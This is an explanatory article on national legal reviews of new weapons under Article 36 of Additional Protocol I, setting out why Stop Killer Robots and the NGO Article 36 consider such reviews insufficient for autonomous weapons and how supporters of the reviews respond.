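# Why Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 consider national weapons reviews insufficient

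## What a national weapons review is, and how it became disputed

In a weapons review, a state that plans to adopt a new weapon checks whether using it would break international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires these reviews. They have become contentious because of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some governments consider national reviews, perhaps improved ones, an adequate safeguard. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), disagrees and wants a treaty. So do two of its founders, Human Rights Watch and Article 36, a UK-based NGO named after the provision.

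### What article 36 requires

Article 36 of the Protocol requires member states to examine every new weapon, and every new way of fighting, during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The duty therefore begins while a weapon is still being studied, and it applies to states that buy arms as well as those that make them. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", which is a broader question than whether the law bans the weapon outright. For example, any use of poison by an army is unlawful, while a very large bomb may be lawful against an isolated barracks but unlawful against a single lorry in a market town.

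The state checks the weapon against the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state. Most of those rules belong to international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, but the rules differ between states. Two governments can review the same anti-personnel mine and correctly reach opposite conclusions if only one has joined the 1997 treaty that bans such mines.

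The article does not explain how to carry out a review. The usual reference is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body in Geneva that promotes the law of armed conflict. The guide offers non-binding advice based on the procedures that six states had released: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they also reviewed weapons, but did not hand over their instructions.

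The ICRC's guide is also old, having been revised in November 2006. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that a new edition was on the way in July 2019. The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) still described the update as a project, meant to reflect current state practice and the difficulties that new technologies pose for reviewers. No new edition appears on the ICRC's publication page for the guide. The account of national practice below therefore describes the situation in 2006 unless a later date is given.

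### How a review runs

A review starts when the office that is developing or buying a weapon notifies the reviewing authority. Lawand and colleagues recommend reviewing the weapon at the concept stage and again as prototypes and test results arrive, and reaching a finding before the state signs a production contract. This is partly to save money, since a government that waits may spend years on a weapon it cannot lawfully use. A state buying from abroad has to reach its own conclusion before it signs, and may not rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's review. "New" means new to that state, so a decades-old missile needs a review when a country first acquires it. A modification that alters a weapon's function also requires a new review.

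Four of the six states gave the job to a standing committee, while Australia and the United States gave it to a single senior military lawyer who consults specialists. Most of these bodies sat inside the defence ministry, though Sweden's government appointed the members of its committee and included an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. The treaty does not require any of these arrangements. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that a state may set up a committee for the occasion, or leave the decision to one official or even to a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, so long as whoever decides knows the law. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system, because the technical experts would be out of reach.

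The reviewers' evidence falls under four heads in the guide:

- a technical description, including the targets the designers had in mind;
- performance data, such as accuracy, failure rates, the area the weapon covers, and whether its users can limit its effects in time and space;
- medical evidence on the wounds it causes and the likely death rate;
- its expected damage to the natural environment.

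Reviewers should also have the power to order more tests. US Army rules, for instance, let the reviewing lawyer require experiments on how a projectile wounds.

Once they have the evidence, the reviewers work through the law in a fixed order. They look first for a specific ban or restriction, such as those on chemical weapons or blinding lasers. If they find none, they turn to the general rules, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, and weapons whose effects cannot be contained. If those rules do not settle the question, they ask whether the weapon conflicts with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a test lawyers call the Martens clause. Throughout, they consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, since almost anything can be misused and, according to the ICRC's commentary on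 the Protocol, states do not have to foresee every misuse.

Some general rules are hard to apply in advance in this way. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and only a commander who knows the particular attack can weigh the two. The reviewer instead asks whether there are foreseeable situations in which forces could use the weapon lawfully, and under what conditions. Lawand and colleagues give the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which an army could hardly use lawfully against targets in a crowded area. They would have the reviewer attach a condition restricting such use, which the armed forces would then write into their rules of engagement.

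Reviewers may approve a weapon without restriction, approve it with conditions, withhold approval until the designers change it, or find that the law prohibits it altogether. In the last case, according to the guide, development or purchase should stop as a matter of law. National systems differed in how firmly they ensured this. The committees in Belgium and Norway advised the head of the armed forces, who then decided. The US Navy's instructions barred it from acquiring or fielding any weapon without a legal review. Sweden and the United States both allowed a higher authority to reconsider the result.

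Each state decides who learns the outcome of its reviews. In at least four of the six, freedom-of-information law covered the reviews, with exceptions for national security, and a US official told an ICRC meeting in 2001 that most American reviews were unclassified. Buchan, writing about states in general about 25 years later, finds that they tend to review in secret and often classify the result, although some have recently explained their procedures. The two accounts are compatible, because an unclassified report can remain unpublished until somebody requests it, and because the United States was probably never typical.

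### What the article leaves open

A state party has no duty to publish its findings or show them to other governments. It must tell the other parties about its procedures, because article 84 of the Protocol requires parties to exchange the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. No international body checks whether a state has carried out a review, or how well. The ICRC guide is only advice, so there is no agreed standard for judging a review.

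States and lawyers also dispute whether countries outside the Protocol must conduct reviews. More than 170 states belong to it, but the United States and Israel do not. A rule can still bind outsiders as customary international law if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law obliges them. Lawand and colleagues wrote that the duty "arguably" applies to every state, reasoning that no state may use illegal weapons, so every state has to find out which weapons are illegal.

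Buchan finds two weaknesses in the claim that customary law requires weapons reviews. The first is poor compliance. The Strategist reported in 2019 that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, though others may do so without disclosing it. The second is that a customary rule depends on states' belief in a legal duty, and the only non-parties known to review their weapons, the United States and Israel, do not accept that they have one. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has told the other states in the autonomous weapons talks that it does not regard article 36 as customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to keep its weapons lawful, but says article 36 does not bind it.

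The ICRC also argues that a duty to review weapons follows from article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan agrees in part, reading article 1 as obliging a state to check a weapon against humanitarian law before its forces deploy it. Article 36 also requires review from the research stage and against all other international law that binds the state. The narrower duty under article 1 looks much easier to defend than the claim that all of article 36 has become customary law, but it would leave a non-party free to develop a weapon for years before any lawyer examined it.

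### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that the weapon's sensors register heat, movement, shape, speed or another signal, and that it fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

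This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it in a crude way, as do the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles and some "loitering munitions", which circle over an area until they find something to attack. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that recommends targets for a human to decide on. Most existing systems attack objects such as missiles, radars or ships, in places without civilians, while an operator watches and can intervene. The ICRC sees militaries moving towards a wider range of targets and situations.

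An autonomous weapon goes through the same review as any other, but the reviewer has more to establish. The ICRC reasons that a reviewer can judge the weapon's normal use only if they can anticipate how it will behave, so the system must be understandable, predictable and explainable. If the weapon learns after approval in a way that changes how it selects or engages targets, the state must review it again. How often that would happen is unsettled. Australia's defence department plans to continue reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service, whereas Buchan reads article 36 as requiring a new review only after a material change.

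Meaningful human control is the campaigners' standard for how far people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. It has no agreed legal definition. In 2016 the NGO Article 36 set out four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting; timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene; and accountability afterwards. Diplomats have since tried other wording. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 draft from the intergovernmental talks, which would prohibit the use of systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

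### The campaigners and the Geneva talks

Human Rights Watch, a New York-based group that investigates abuses worldwide, co-founded the coalition now known as Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. A month later it published *Losing Humanity*, an early case against autonomous weapons, and in April 2013 the coalition launched publicly as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Another founding member was Article 36, an NGO that works for public scrutiny of how states develop and use weapons. By 2024 the coalition had grown to more than 250 organisations in over 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. Because the three groups share people and projects as well as a goal, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, for example, has written reports with Human Rights Watch and studied weapons reviews with Article 36. The ICRC is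 not part of the coalition, but it has also called for new binding rules since 2021.

All of them have pressed their case mainly at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty framework to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon they decide to restrict. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia did so in November 2026 by refusing to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a formal expert group, which has met every year since.

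As early as 2001, the CCW's parties had urged all states to conduct weapons reviews. At the CCW's 2015 meetings, several governments presented reviews as a necessary response to autonomous weapons, particularly while no international agreement existed. Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States outlined their procedures. There were also proposals for states to share their procedures, develop common standards from them, and train more people to examine autonomous systems. At the April 2016 meeting, Israel endorsed reviews too, and the NGO Article 36 gave delegates a briefing paper that welcomed better reviews but called them insufficient for autonomous weapons.

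## The campaigners' case against relying on national reviews

The campaigners set out their case in two texts from 2016. Minor's *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016) was the NGO Article 36's briefing for the CCW's April meeting. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, followed in December. It answers 16 objections to a ban on autonomous weapons, including the claim that weapons reviews can deal with the dangers ("Contention #10").

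William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, told the 2015 expert meeting in Geneva that "the proper answer has to be ensuring that states properly review weapons". The British government described reviews to the same meeting as a process developed "exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". On this view, a ban would add nothing, because a weapon that no army could use lawfully would fail its review.

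The campaigners make six arguments against relying on national reviews. They say that few states conduct reviews and that states keep the results secret. Each state is also judging a weapon it already wants, and methods and legal standards vary from state to state. Reviewers assess one weapon at a time and mostly leave out ethics, policing and international security. Finally, states have not agreed on a rule on human control for reviewers to apply.

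### How many states conduct reviews

A state with no review procedure could develop or buy an autonomous weapon before any lawyer had examined it. Fewer than 30 states are known to have a procedure, according to the NGO Article 36 and to Human Rights Watch, which took the figure from Article 36. Article 36 cited a 2015 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and a 2012 journal article by Rappert, Moyes and colleagues, *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*.

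Rappert and colleagues had sorted 23 states by how much they had disclosed. Seven had made details of a formal review process public, and three more (Denmark, France and Germany) probably had one. The remaining 13 had only indicated that they might have some procedure, formal or informal, so "fewer than 30" was a generous upper limit.

Later evidence points to a lower number. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) published nine governments' answers to a questionnaire. Germany, New Zealand and Switzerland were new to the public record, which brought the number of states with a published procedure to ten. Russia outlined its procedure to the CCW in 2015, France has told the ICRC that it reviews weapons, and Buchan adds Israel and Denmark, whose military manual calls for reviews. The total of 14 is consistent with the figure of "fewer than 20" that The Strategist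 gave in 2019 and Buchan repeated in 2026. The drop from 30 to 20 probably reflects stricter counting rather than states giving up reviews.

Additional Protocol I had 174 parties in June 2024, according to the ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024). Even if 20 states review their weapons, that count includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties, so only about a tenth of the parties are known to do what article 36 requires. Supporters of reviews accept that few states conduct them. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) call reviews a critical safeguard but concede that "limited state practice" weakens them.

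The true number could be higher, since a state may review weapons without disclosing it. Israel, for instance, was missing from the 2012 list. The 14 include several of the world's main arms producers, so reviews are probably least common among states that buy their weapons. According to Rappert and colleagues, some of these buyers appeared to rely on the reviews of larger military powers, although article 36 requires each party to conduct its own.

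### Secret results, and states as judges of their own weapons

The campaigners argue that secrecy removes the pressure to review weapons properly. Human Rights Watch reasons that a government has little incentive to pay for rigorous tests if nobody outside can learn whether it ran them. The incentive is even weaker for autonomous weapons, which SIPRI (2015) found take significant technical and financial resources to review.

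Practice varies more than the two texts suggest. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that anyone may ask to see Sweden's decisions and unclassified documents, and that New Zealand's records may also be available under its freedom-of-information law. Belgium does not classify its reviews but shows them only to officials who need them. The United States told SIPRI that it classifies its review records because they contain secret and commercially sensitive information. This seems to conflict with an American official's statement in 2001 that most reviews were unclassified, but the more recent answer is probably the better guide.

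The campaigners also object that the state that wants a weapon decides whether it is lawful. The NGO Article 36 pointed out that only governments considering autonomous weapons would review them, while other states would have no formal way to comment or object. Rappert and colleagues describe how this could bias a review without anyone acting in bad faith. Once a ministry has spent years and large sums on a technology, its lawyers may feel pressure, perhaps unspoken, to defend it. They may accept confident claims about its military value while demanding clear evidence of long-term harm, which rarely exists for a new technology. Moyes and Nash (2012) argue that governments worry about medicines that might hurt their own citizens but generally expect a weapon's victims to live elsewhere.

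These are reasons to expect bias rather than evidence of it, and some countries guard against it better than others. Sweden's review body is independent of the government, although it can only give advice. In Belgium, the experts responsible for acquiring a weapon take part in its review.

### Whether a review has ever stopped a weapon

Secrecy and self-interest would matter less if reviews regularly kept unlawful weapons out of service, but Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that there were no known examples of a state halting a weapon's development or production because it had failed a review. Nor was any state known to have disclosed information about a review that rejected a weapon.

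Its footnotes for both statements cite the NGO's briefing, which makes the weaker claim that there was "a lack of evidence" that reviews had prevented the adoption of problematic weapons. The briefing in turn cites a 2012 article by Rappert and colleagues. The closest remark there is that they knew of "few if any" cases in which a state had found a weapon problematic in a review and then promoted a new international standard on it. That is a different claim, since a state could reject dozens of weapons without promoting a standard on any of them. The sources are also not fully independent of each other, because Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who co-wrote the 2012 article, helped to run the NGO.

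Human Rights Watch's wording is defensible as a description of what was publicly known. But the public record might look much the same whether reviewers never rejected a weapon or often did. Dutch reviewers, for example, can reject a weapon, but if they are likely to do so, they warn the requesting service early so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. A weapon dropped at that stage is never formally rejected.

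There is better evidence that reviews change how armed forces use weapons. The Netherlands told SIPRI that it had approved only very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and that the conditions bind its forces. Belgium's reviewers used studies of how projectiles strike the human body to suggest lawful ways of using less-lethal weapons, including minimum distances. In 2015 the Dutch re-examined an earlier opinion and extensively rewrote it. Rappert and colleagues had found few if any cases of states revisiting a review because of evidence of harm. The Dutch case may be an exception, but Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say what prompted the change. This evidence all comes from governments' accounts of their own reviews, and conditions have little effect if troops ignore them. Still, it is enough to doubt that reviews are a formality everywhere.

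### Different methods and standards

The NGO expected states with different legal cultures to reach inconsistent verdicts on autonomous weapons, some of them too permissive. Human Rights Watch thought the need to examine software as well as hardware would widen the differences. Some inconsistency is legitimate because states have joined different treaties, but the campaigners worry that two states bound by the same rules could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

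In the answers Boulanin and Verbruggen collected in 2017, national review procedures differed widely in how binding their findings were and in what reviewers considered besides humanitarian law.

| State | Force of the finding | What reviewers consider beyond humanitarian law |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Advisory, usually followed | Human rights law, especially the right to life |
| Germany | Binding unless overruled, but does not settle whether to buy | Humanitarian law is the primary test |
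| Netherlands | Binding once the minister approves it | Human rights law where it gives specific guidance on weapons; some ethical and policy concerns |
| New Zealand | Binding, with no appeal | Other treaties that bind the state; likely changes in the law |
| Norway | Advisory, but carries significant weight | Rules likely to bind Norway soon; ethical concerns |
| Sweden | Advisory, open to appeal | Human rights and disarmament law |
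| Switzerland | Purchase requires confirmation that the weapon is lawful | Human rights law, if the weapon might serve in law enforcement |
| United Kingdom | Formal written advice, checked by a second lawyer | Applicable human rights law |
| United States | Legal opinion, required by policy | Arms control agreements and domestic law; human rights law not usually considered |

States also differ in the evidence they require. German reviewers must receive a statement of the weapon's reliability. Dutch reviewers usually leave reliability to the procurement process, although they do examine concerns about targeting. That division may work for a rifle, but in an autonomous weapon, a failure to recognise the right target is both a product fault and a possible breach of the law. In the United States, the army, navy and air force each apply their own regulations instead of following a single procedure.

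Sanders and Copeland, who support reviews, acknowledge that there are no standard methods, so the campaigners are right that methods differ. Their prediction that outcomes will also differ is reasonable, but neither text gives an example of two states reaching opposite verdicts on the same weapon.

The NGO's description of the known review teams as consisting largely of legal experts is less well supported. The permanent members of Belgium's commission include a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology, and the Dutch commission includes the head of the military medical service. Their presence does not establish whether such teams know enough about software.

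### Judging one weapon at a time

The NGO also argued that reviews are poorly suited to the problem because a reviewer usually sees a single purchase, whereas the concern about autonomous weapons is a shift in human control over force that a whole set of technologies makes possible. A navy might, for example, win approval for an autonomous gun that shoots down missiles, then for one that also fires on small boats, and then for one that fires on people at the water's edge. Each request modestly extends the last, and each approval serves as a precedent for the next. A government could end up with a weapon that it would have refused if it had considered the whole sequence at the start.

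Development can continue until the state decides to hold a review, and by then the ministry may already have decided to buy the weapon, leaving the reviewers with only a narrow legal check. The NGO thought small teams of officials should not be left to make what it saw as decisions about the future of warfare, and wanted governments to make them together.

National practice gives this argument some support. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, and letting machines select targets could reasonably count as a method. Yet the Netherlands, which set up its review commission in 1978, had reviewed only one method of warfare by 2017. US policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods, although American lawyers advise on them where they think it appropriate.

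Human Rights Watch adds that military reviews concern armed conflict, so they would not consider the risk that police will use autonomous weapons or the ethical objection to letting machines decide whom to kill. This claim is too strong. Belgium considers the right to life, Sweden's review body also examines weapons for the police and coast guard, and Norway and the Netherlands give ethics some consideration. Human Rights Watch was more accurate when it wrote that some states consider human rights law and others do not.

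The campaigners have a better case on international security. Human Rights Watch cites a November 2015 statement in which India asked states to assess how the spread of autonomous weapons would affect international security, as well as whether the weapons were lawful. A reviewer could correctly find that a weapon is lawful even if its adoption would start an arms race, because a review under article 36 covers only the legality of the weapon's use.

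### No agreed rule on human control

A determined government could correct many of these faults on its own by publishing its findings, making its reviewers independent and having them consider human rights law. But it could not create an international rule on how much control people must keep over a weapon, which the NGO saw as the main thing missing.

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the general rules of humanitarian law do not specify how much human control an attack requires. Rappert and colleagues warned in 2012 that reviewers could carry out a broad and careful review and still reasonably conclude that existing law permits a new technology or does not address it. One competent reviewer might therefore require a person to approve every attack, while another requires only that a person activate the weapon, and there would be no agreed text to show which of them is right.

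Without such a rule, reviewers can still restrict or reject a weapon, but each state would decide for itself when to do so. Buchan argues that if the technical experts cannot show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to limit it to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may find that forces cannot lawfully use the weapon at all.

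Of the six claims, this one is the strongest argument for a treaty, because no state can create a common rule by improving its own reviews. But it assumes that the law should require a particular level of human control in addition to distinction, proportionality and precautions, which many supporters of reviews would dispute. Anyone who thinks those three rules are enough will see no need for a treaty to add another.

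### Better reviews, in a separate discussion

The campaigners have never opposed reviews. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch recommended a ban, but also urged states to review technologies that could lead to fully autonomous weapons from the start of their development. In 2016 the NGO Article 36 called better reviews "welcome and necessary", but asked the CCW to discuss them separately and for all weapons. Human Rights Watch took the same position. This was partly tactical, because the United States had just proposed a non-binding document on how to conduct reviews, and the campaigners feared that such work would use up the time and effort needed for a treaty. Article 36 also thought that talks confined to autonomous weapons would do little to improve reviews of other weapons.

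The NGO looked for ideas outside the armed forces by working with the Harvard clinic to study how the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and the police use of less-lethal weapons. In each field, officials have to make workable rules about products or activities whose risks they only partly understand. The early findings suggested that weapons reviews should have several phases, that new evidence of harm should trigger a further review, that independent bodies should help enforce compliance, and that it should be clear which politicians answer for the outcome.

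The comparison with medicines is older than the debate over autonomous weapons. After the widespread use of CS tear gas in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, a British government inquiry, the Himsworth Committee, concluded that officials should approve such agents more like drugs than weapons. Rappert and colleagues took this to mean testing a weapon before deployment in a way outsiders can scrutinise, publishing the evidence and the criteria for the decision, and monitoring the weapon's effects in use, as regulators monitor the side effects of drugs.

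The NGO accepted that not every feature of these systems would carry over to weapons. The comparison also weakens part of its case, because national and European authorities regulate medicines without a separate treaty for each dangerous drug. This suggests that governments could correct secrecy and self-assessment domestically. Moyes and Nash's point about foreign victims may explain why so few governments have tried.

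Human Rights Watch has since developed the point about policing in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), another joint report with the Harvard clinic. The report assesses autonomous weapons against human rights law, including the rights to life, privacy and peaceful assembly, and covers law enforcement as well as war. A duty to review new means of warfare offers the least protection in law enforcement, because a police force may buy an autonomous weapon that its country's military reviewers never see.

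## The case for national reviews, and for improving them

Supporters of weapons reviews disagree about how much reviews can achieve. Some governments and lawyers argue that existing law, applied through reviews, already deals with autonomous weapons. Others want states to review weapons more openly and use more similar methods, and some of these would also accept a treaty.

### Why existing law might be enough

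When states drafted Additional Protocol I, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, and article 36 gave the task to each state. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount this history in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy. Experts preparing for those negotiations had already discussed "the automation of the battlefield". This lends some support to Britain's claim in 2015 that the review process was made for such situations, although the drafters wrote no specific rule on automation.

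Reviews also avoid a long argument in Geneva over which weapons count as autonomous. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, compared the definitions then in use. Britain reserved the term for machines with a human level of understanding, so in its view no autonomous weapon yet existed, while the American definition included weapons already in service. A treaty has to settle on a definition. Because article 36 covers every new weapon, a reviewer can examine whichever functions the designers have automated without deciding whether the weapon counts as autonomous.

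For the same reason, reviews can reach systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons might miss. Britain reviews sights, data links and software that processes target data, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Buchan argues that article 36 also applies to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli AI systems that suggest people and buildings to attack but leave the decision to officers. Not every state reviews so broadly. The United States, for example, reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

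Reviewers can see evidence that governments would be unlikely to show a diplomatic conference. Britain's reviewers, who are serving military lawyers, require procurement teams to hand over all relevant documents, including live-firing results and computer modelling. They give advice when the ministry first commits money, when it commits to buying, and when the finished equipment enters service. The procurement team checks each draft review for technical mistakes. The ministry acknowledges growing outside interest in reviews but says that national security will always limit openness. The concern is reasonable, since an enemy who read in a review when a sensor fails could use that to evade the weapon.

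The main legal argument is that a weapon's lawfulness usually depends on where and how forces use it. Some munitions already recognise vehicles by their shape and attack them, but cannot judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Boulanin reports that such weapons are generally thought lawful only in certain circumstances, usually uncluttered places where civilians are unlikely to be. A review can approve them for use in those circumstances, whereas a general ban would forbid them everywhere. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, although some uses would be. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman favoured adapting existing law gradually over banning the technology in advance.

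The United States also had an answer to the complaint that reviewers lack a rule on human control. In the American opening statement to the April 2016 meeting, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) objected that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. Meier preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the relationship between people and a weapon extends through its whole development and use, not just the moment of attack. A review that follows a weapon from its early design could examine that whole relationship. But "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and each state would still decide for itself what level of judgment was appropriate.

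The United States has since accepted, in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, that states should set out specifically how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It maintained that this law already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations, and pointed to draft articles it had proposed with other governments to set out how they apply. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists eleven sponsors of draft articles based on humanitarian law, including Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

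In 2016, Britain appeared to be the only state that had explicitly ruled out new international law, according to *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a paper by the NGO Article 36. Britain argued that national weapons reviews would be enough. Sponsoring a text on how existing law applies concedes part of the campaigners' case, though it does not commit Britain to new obligations, because reviewers would not need such a text if the general rules already answered their questions.

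### Proposals for more open and more uniform reviews

The United States suggested in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) that the CCW's parties discuss best practices. In April 2016 it proposed a non-binding document describing a comprehensive review process, with policy, technical, legal and operational practices that states "could consider using". Meier expected this to make reviews of all kinds of weapons more consistent, and thought states could begin while they still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. The United States did not propose that governments disclose their findings, or even reveal that they had reviewed a particular weapon.

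Most later proposals have also concerned procedure. A joint paper by the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2017 explained how reviews work and encouraged states to share their experience. In 2020, as Buchan notes, France recommended that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. The American statement *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020) suggested that officials consult lawyers regularly while developing or buying a weapon, and that lawyers review modified systems.

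The CCW expert group went a little further in its 2023 consensus report, agreeing that reviews of autonomous weapons should consider technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of target. In *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* (2024), Liivoja, who has attended the group in government and academic delegations, points out that this passage addresses the quality of a review as well as the duty to hold one. The report only gently encourages states to exchange good practice, because many had raised security and commercial concerns.

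Australia has taken the most sustained initiative since then. Researchers collected what states had told the expert group about reviews over the previous decade for a meeting in Sydney in March 2023. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, 2024) reports that positions had barely developed in that time. The meeting's participants still produced 30 elements of possible good practice. Eight states sent experts to a second meeting in April 2024 (*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). Government experts presented their national practice at a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025 (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Goussac and Liivoja, who have helped compile a fuller set of good practices, want states to be open about how they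 review military AI even if they cannot reveal the results.

The Netherlands has shown that a state can also reveal the results of its reviews. In *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024), Hans Boddens Hosang, the Dutch defence ministry's head of international law, explains that the ministry's review commission re-examined all its past opinions and in 2020 advised the minister to release almost all of them. The ministry now publishes new opinions whenever possible. It removes sensitive passages, and can put classified details in a separate annex or let members of parliament read a document in confidence.

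Boddens Hosang also weakens the usual argument for secrecy. Manufacturers' publicity, public tenders and the specialist press already reveal much about what armies own. The sensitive information is usually how forces will use a weapon in a particular operation, which a review does not address. The Dutch ministry has found that the benefits of publication "far outweigh" its concerns. Publication lets other states reviewing the same product compare their work, and it shows states without a procedure how one operates. However, it does not reveal cases where reviewers quietly persuaded a service to withdraw a weapon before they gave an opinion.

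Even some supporters of reviews criticise common procedures. Boulanin cites two experienced practitioners, Justin McClelland and Hays Parks, who doubted that one model could suit every state. McClelland thought a uniform system would make it harder for governments to fit reviews into their own ways of buying arms. This argument is stronger against identical committees than against common criteria, because a small state could assess the same evidence as a large one with a much simpler organisation.

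### Testing a weapon for the unexpected

Machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing its rules, makes a weapon's behaviour hard to predict. Buchan explains that developers often cannot say why such a system reaches its results, so if it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well in tests, that may be due more to luck than to sound design. The training examples may also be biased or incomplete, leaving the system unprepared for new surroundings. An enemy could exploit these weaknesses, for instance by changing a school bus's appearance so that the system classifies it as a military vehicle.

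More testing helps, but it cannot rule out errors. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield. At a 2018 event covered in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that autonomy works only within a "design space", the conditions its designers intended, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. He considered perfect predictability impossible and recommended extensive testing and competent operators.

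Simulation allows many more trials than live firing, and the expert group's 2026 draft text referred to testing in "realistic simulations". In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots warned that these would only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons behave, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It said the tests would be unreliable for more complex systems.

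The statement gives no evidence for this, but there is good reason to take it seriously. Boulanin observes that an autonomous system's software rests on a model of the world and may react unexpectedly to events the model leaves out. A simulation is also a model. If its makers overlook the same events as the weapon's designers, the weapon will pass the test and may still fail in combat. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out, but it is still useful for reviewing complex systems, because a reviewer has strong grounds to reject a weapon that attacks simulated civilians.

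Human supervision is not a complete safeguard either. Boulanin warns of automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a computer's solution and stop looking for evidence against it. The review therefore has to consider how operators behave when using the weapon, as well as how accurate its sensors are. To reduce the cost of testing, Boulanin wants states to cooperate and share information on how to do it.

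### When a change requires another review

Software usually changes after reviewers approve it. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because developers have to keep changing it to maintain or improve its safety and performance. The UK Ministry of Defence says it reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Buchan's test is less strict and requires another review only after a material change. Software that protects a state's own networks would need another review if engineers modified it to attack an enemy's networks, but a drone would not need one if they made it lighter to save fuel.

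Those examples are easy because the purpose of each change is obvious. Suppose engineers retrain a target-recognition program on new images. Its purpose hasn't changed, but it may now mistake a tractor for a missile launcher, and only testing can show whether the change is material. A state that waited for signs of a material change could miss the updates that most needed a review. It would reduce that risk by testing the software after every update and calling in lawyers when the results shift. If a weapon kept learning during an operation, there would be no time for these tests unless its users froze the software after approval.

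War makes the timing harder still. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a 2025 article from the Lieber Institute, discusses how the need to modify autonomous weapons quickly against enemy deception fits with the duty to review those changes. *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), from HLS PILAC, Harvard's programme on law and armed conflict, reports that the ICRC brought legal advisers, military practitioners and engineers together in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss reviews of weapons that many groups develop and modify. Britain allows its lawyers to review urgently needed weapons orally and write fuller advice later. That may be adequate for a familiar weapon with a new part, but a quick legal opinion cannot replace tests of retrained software.

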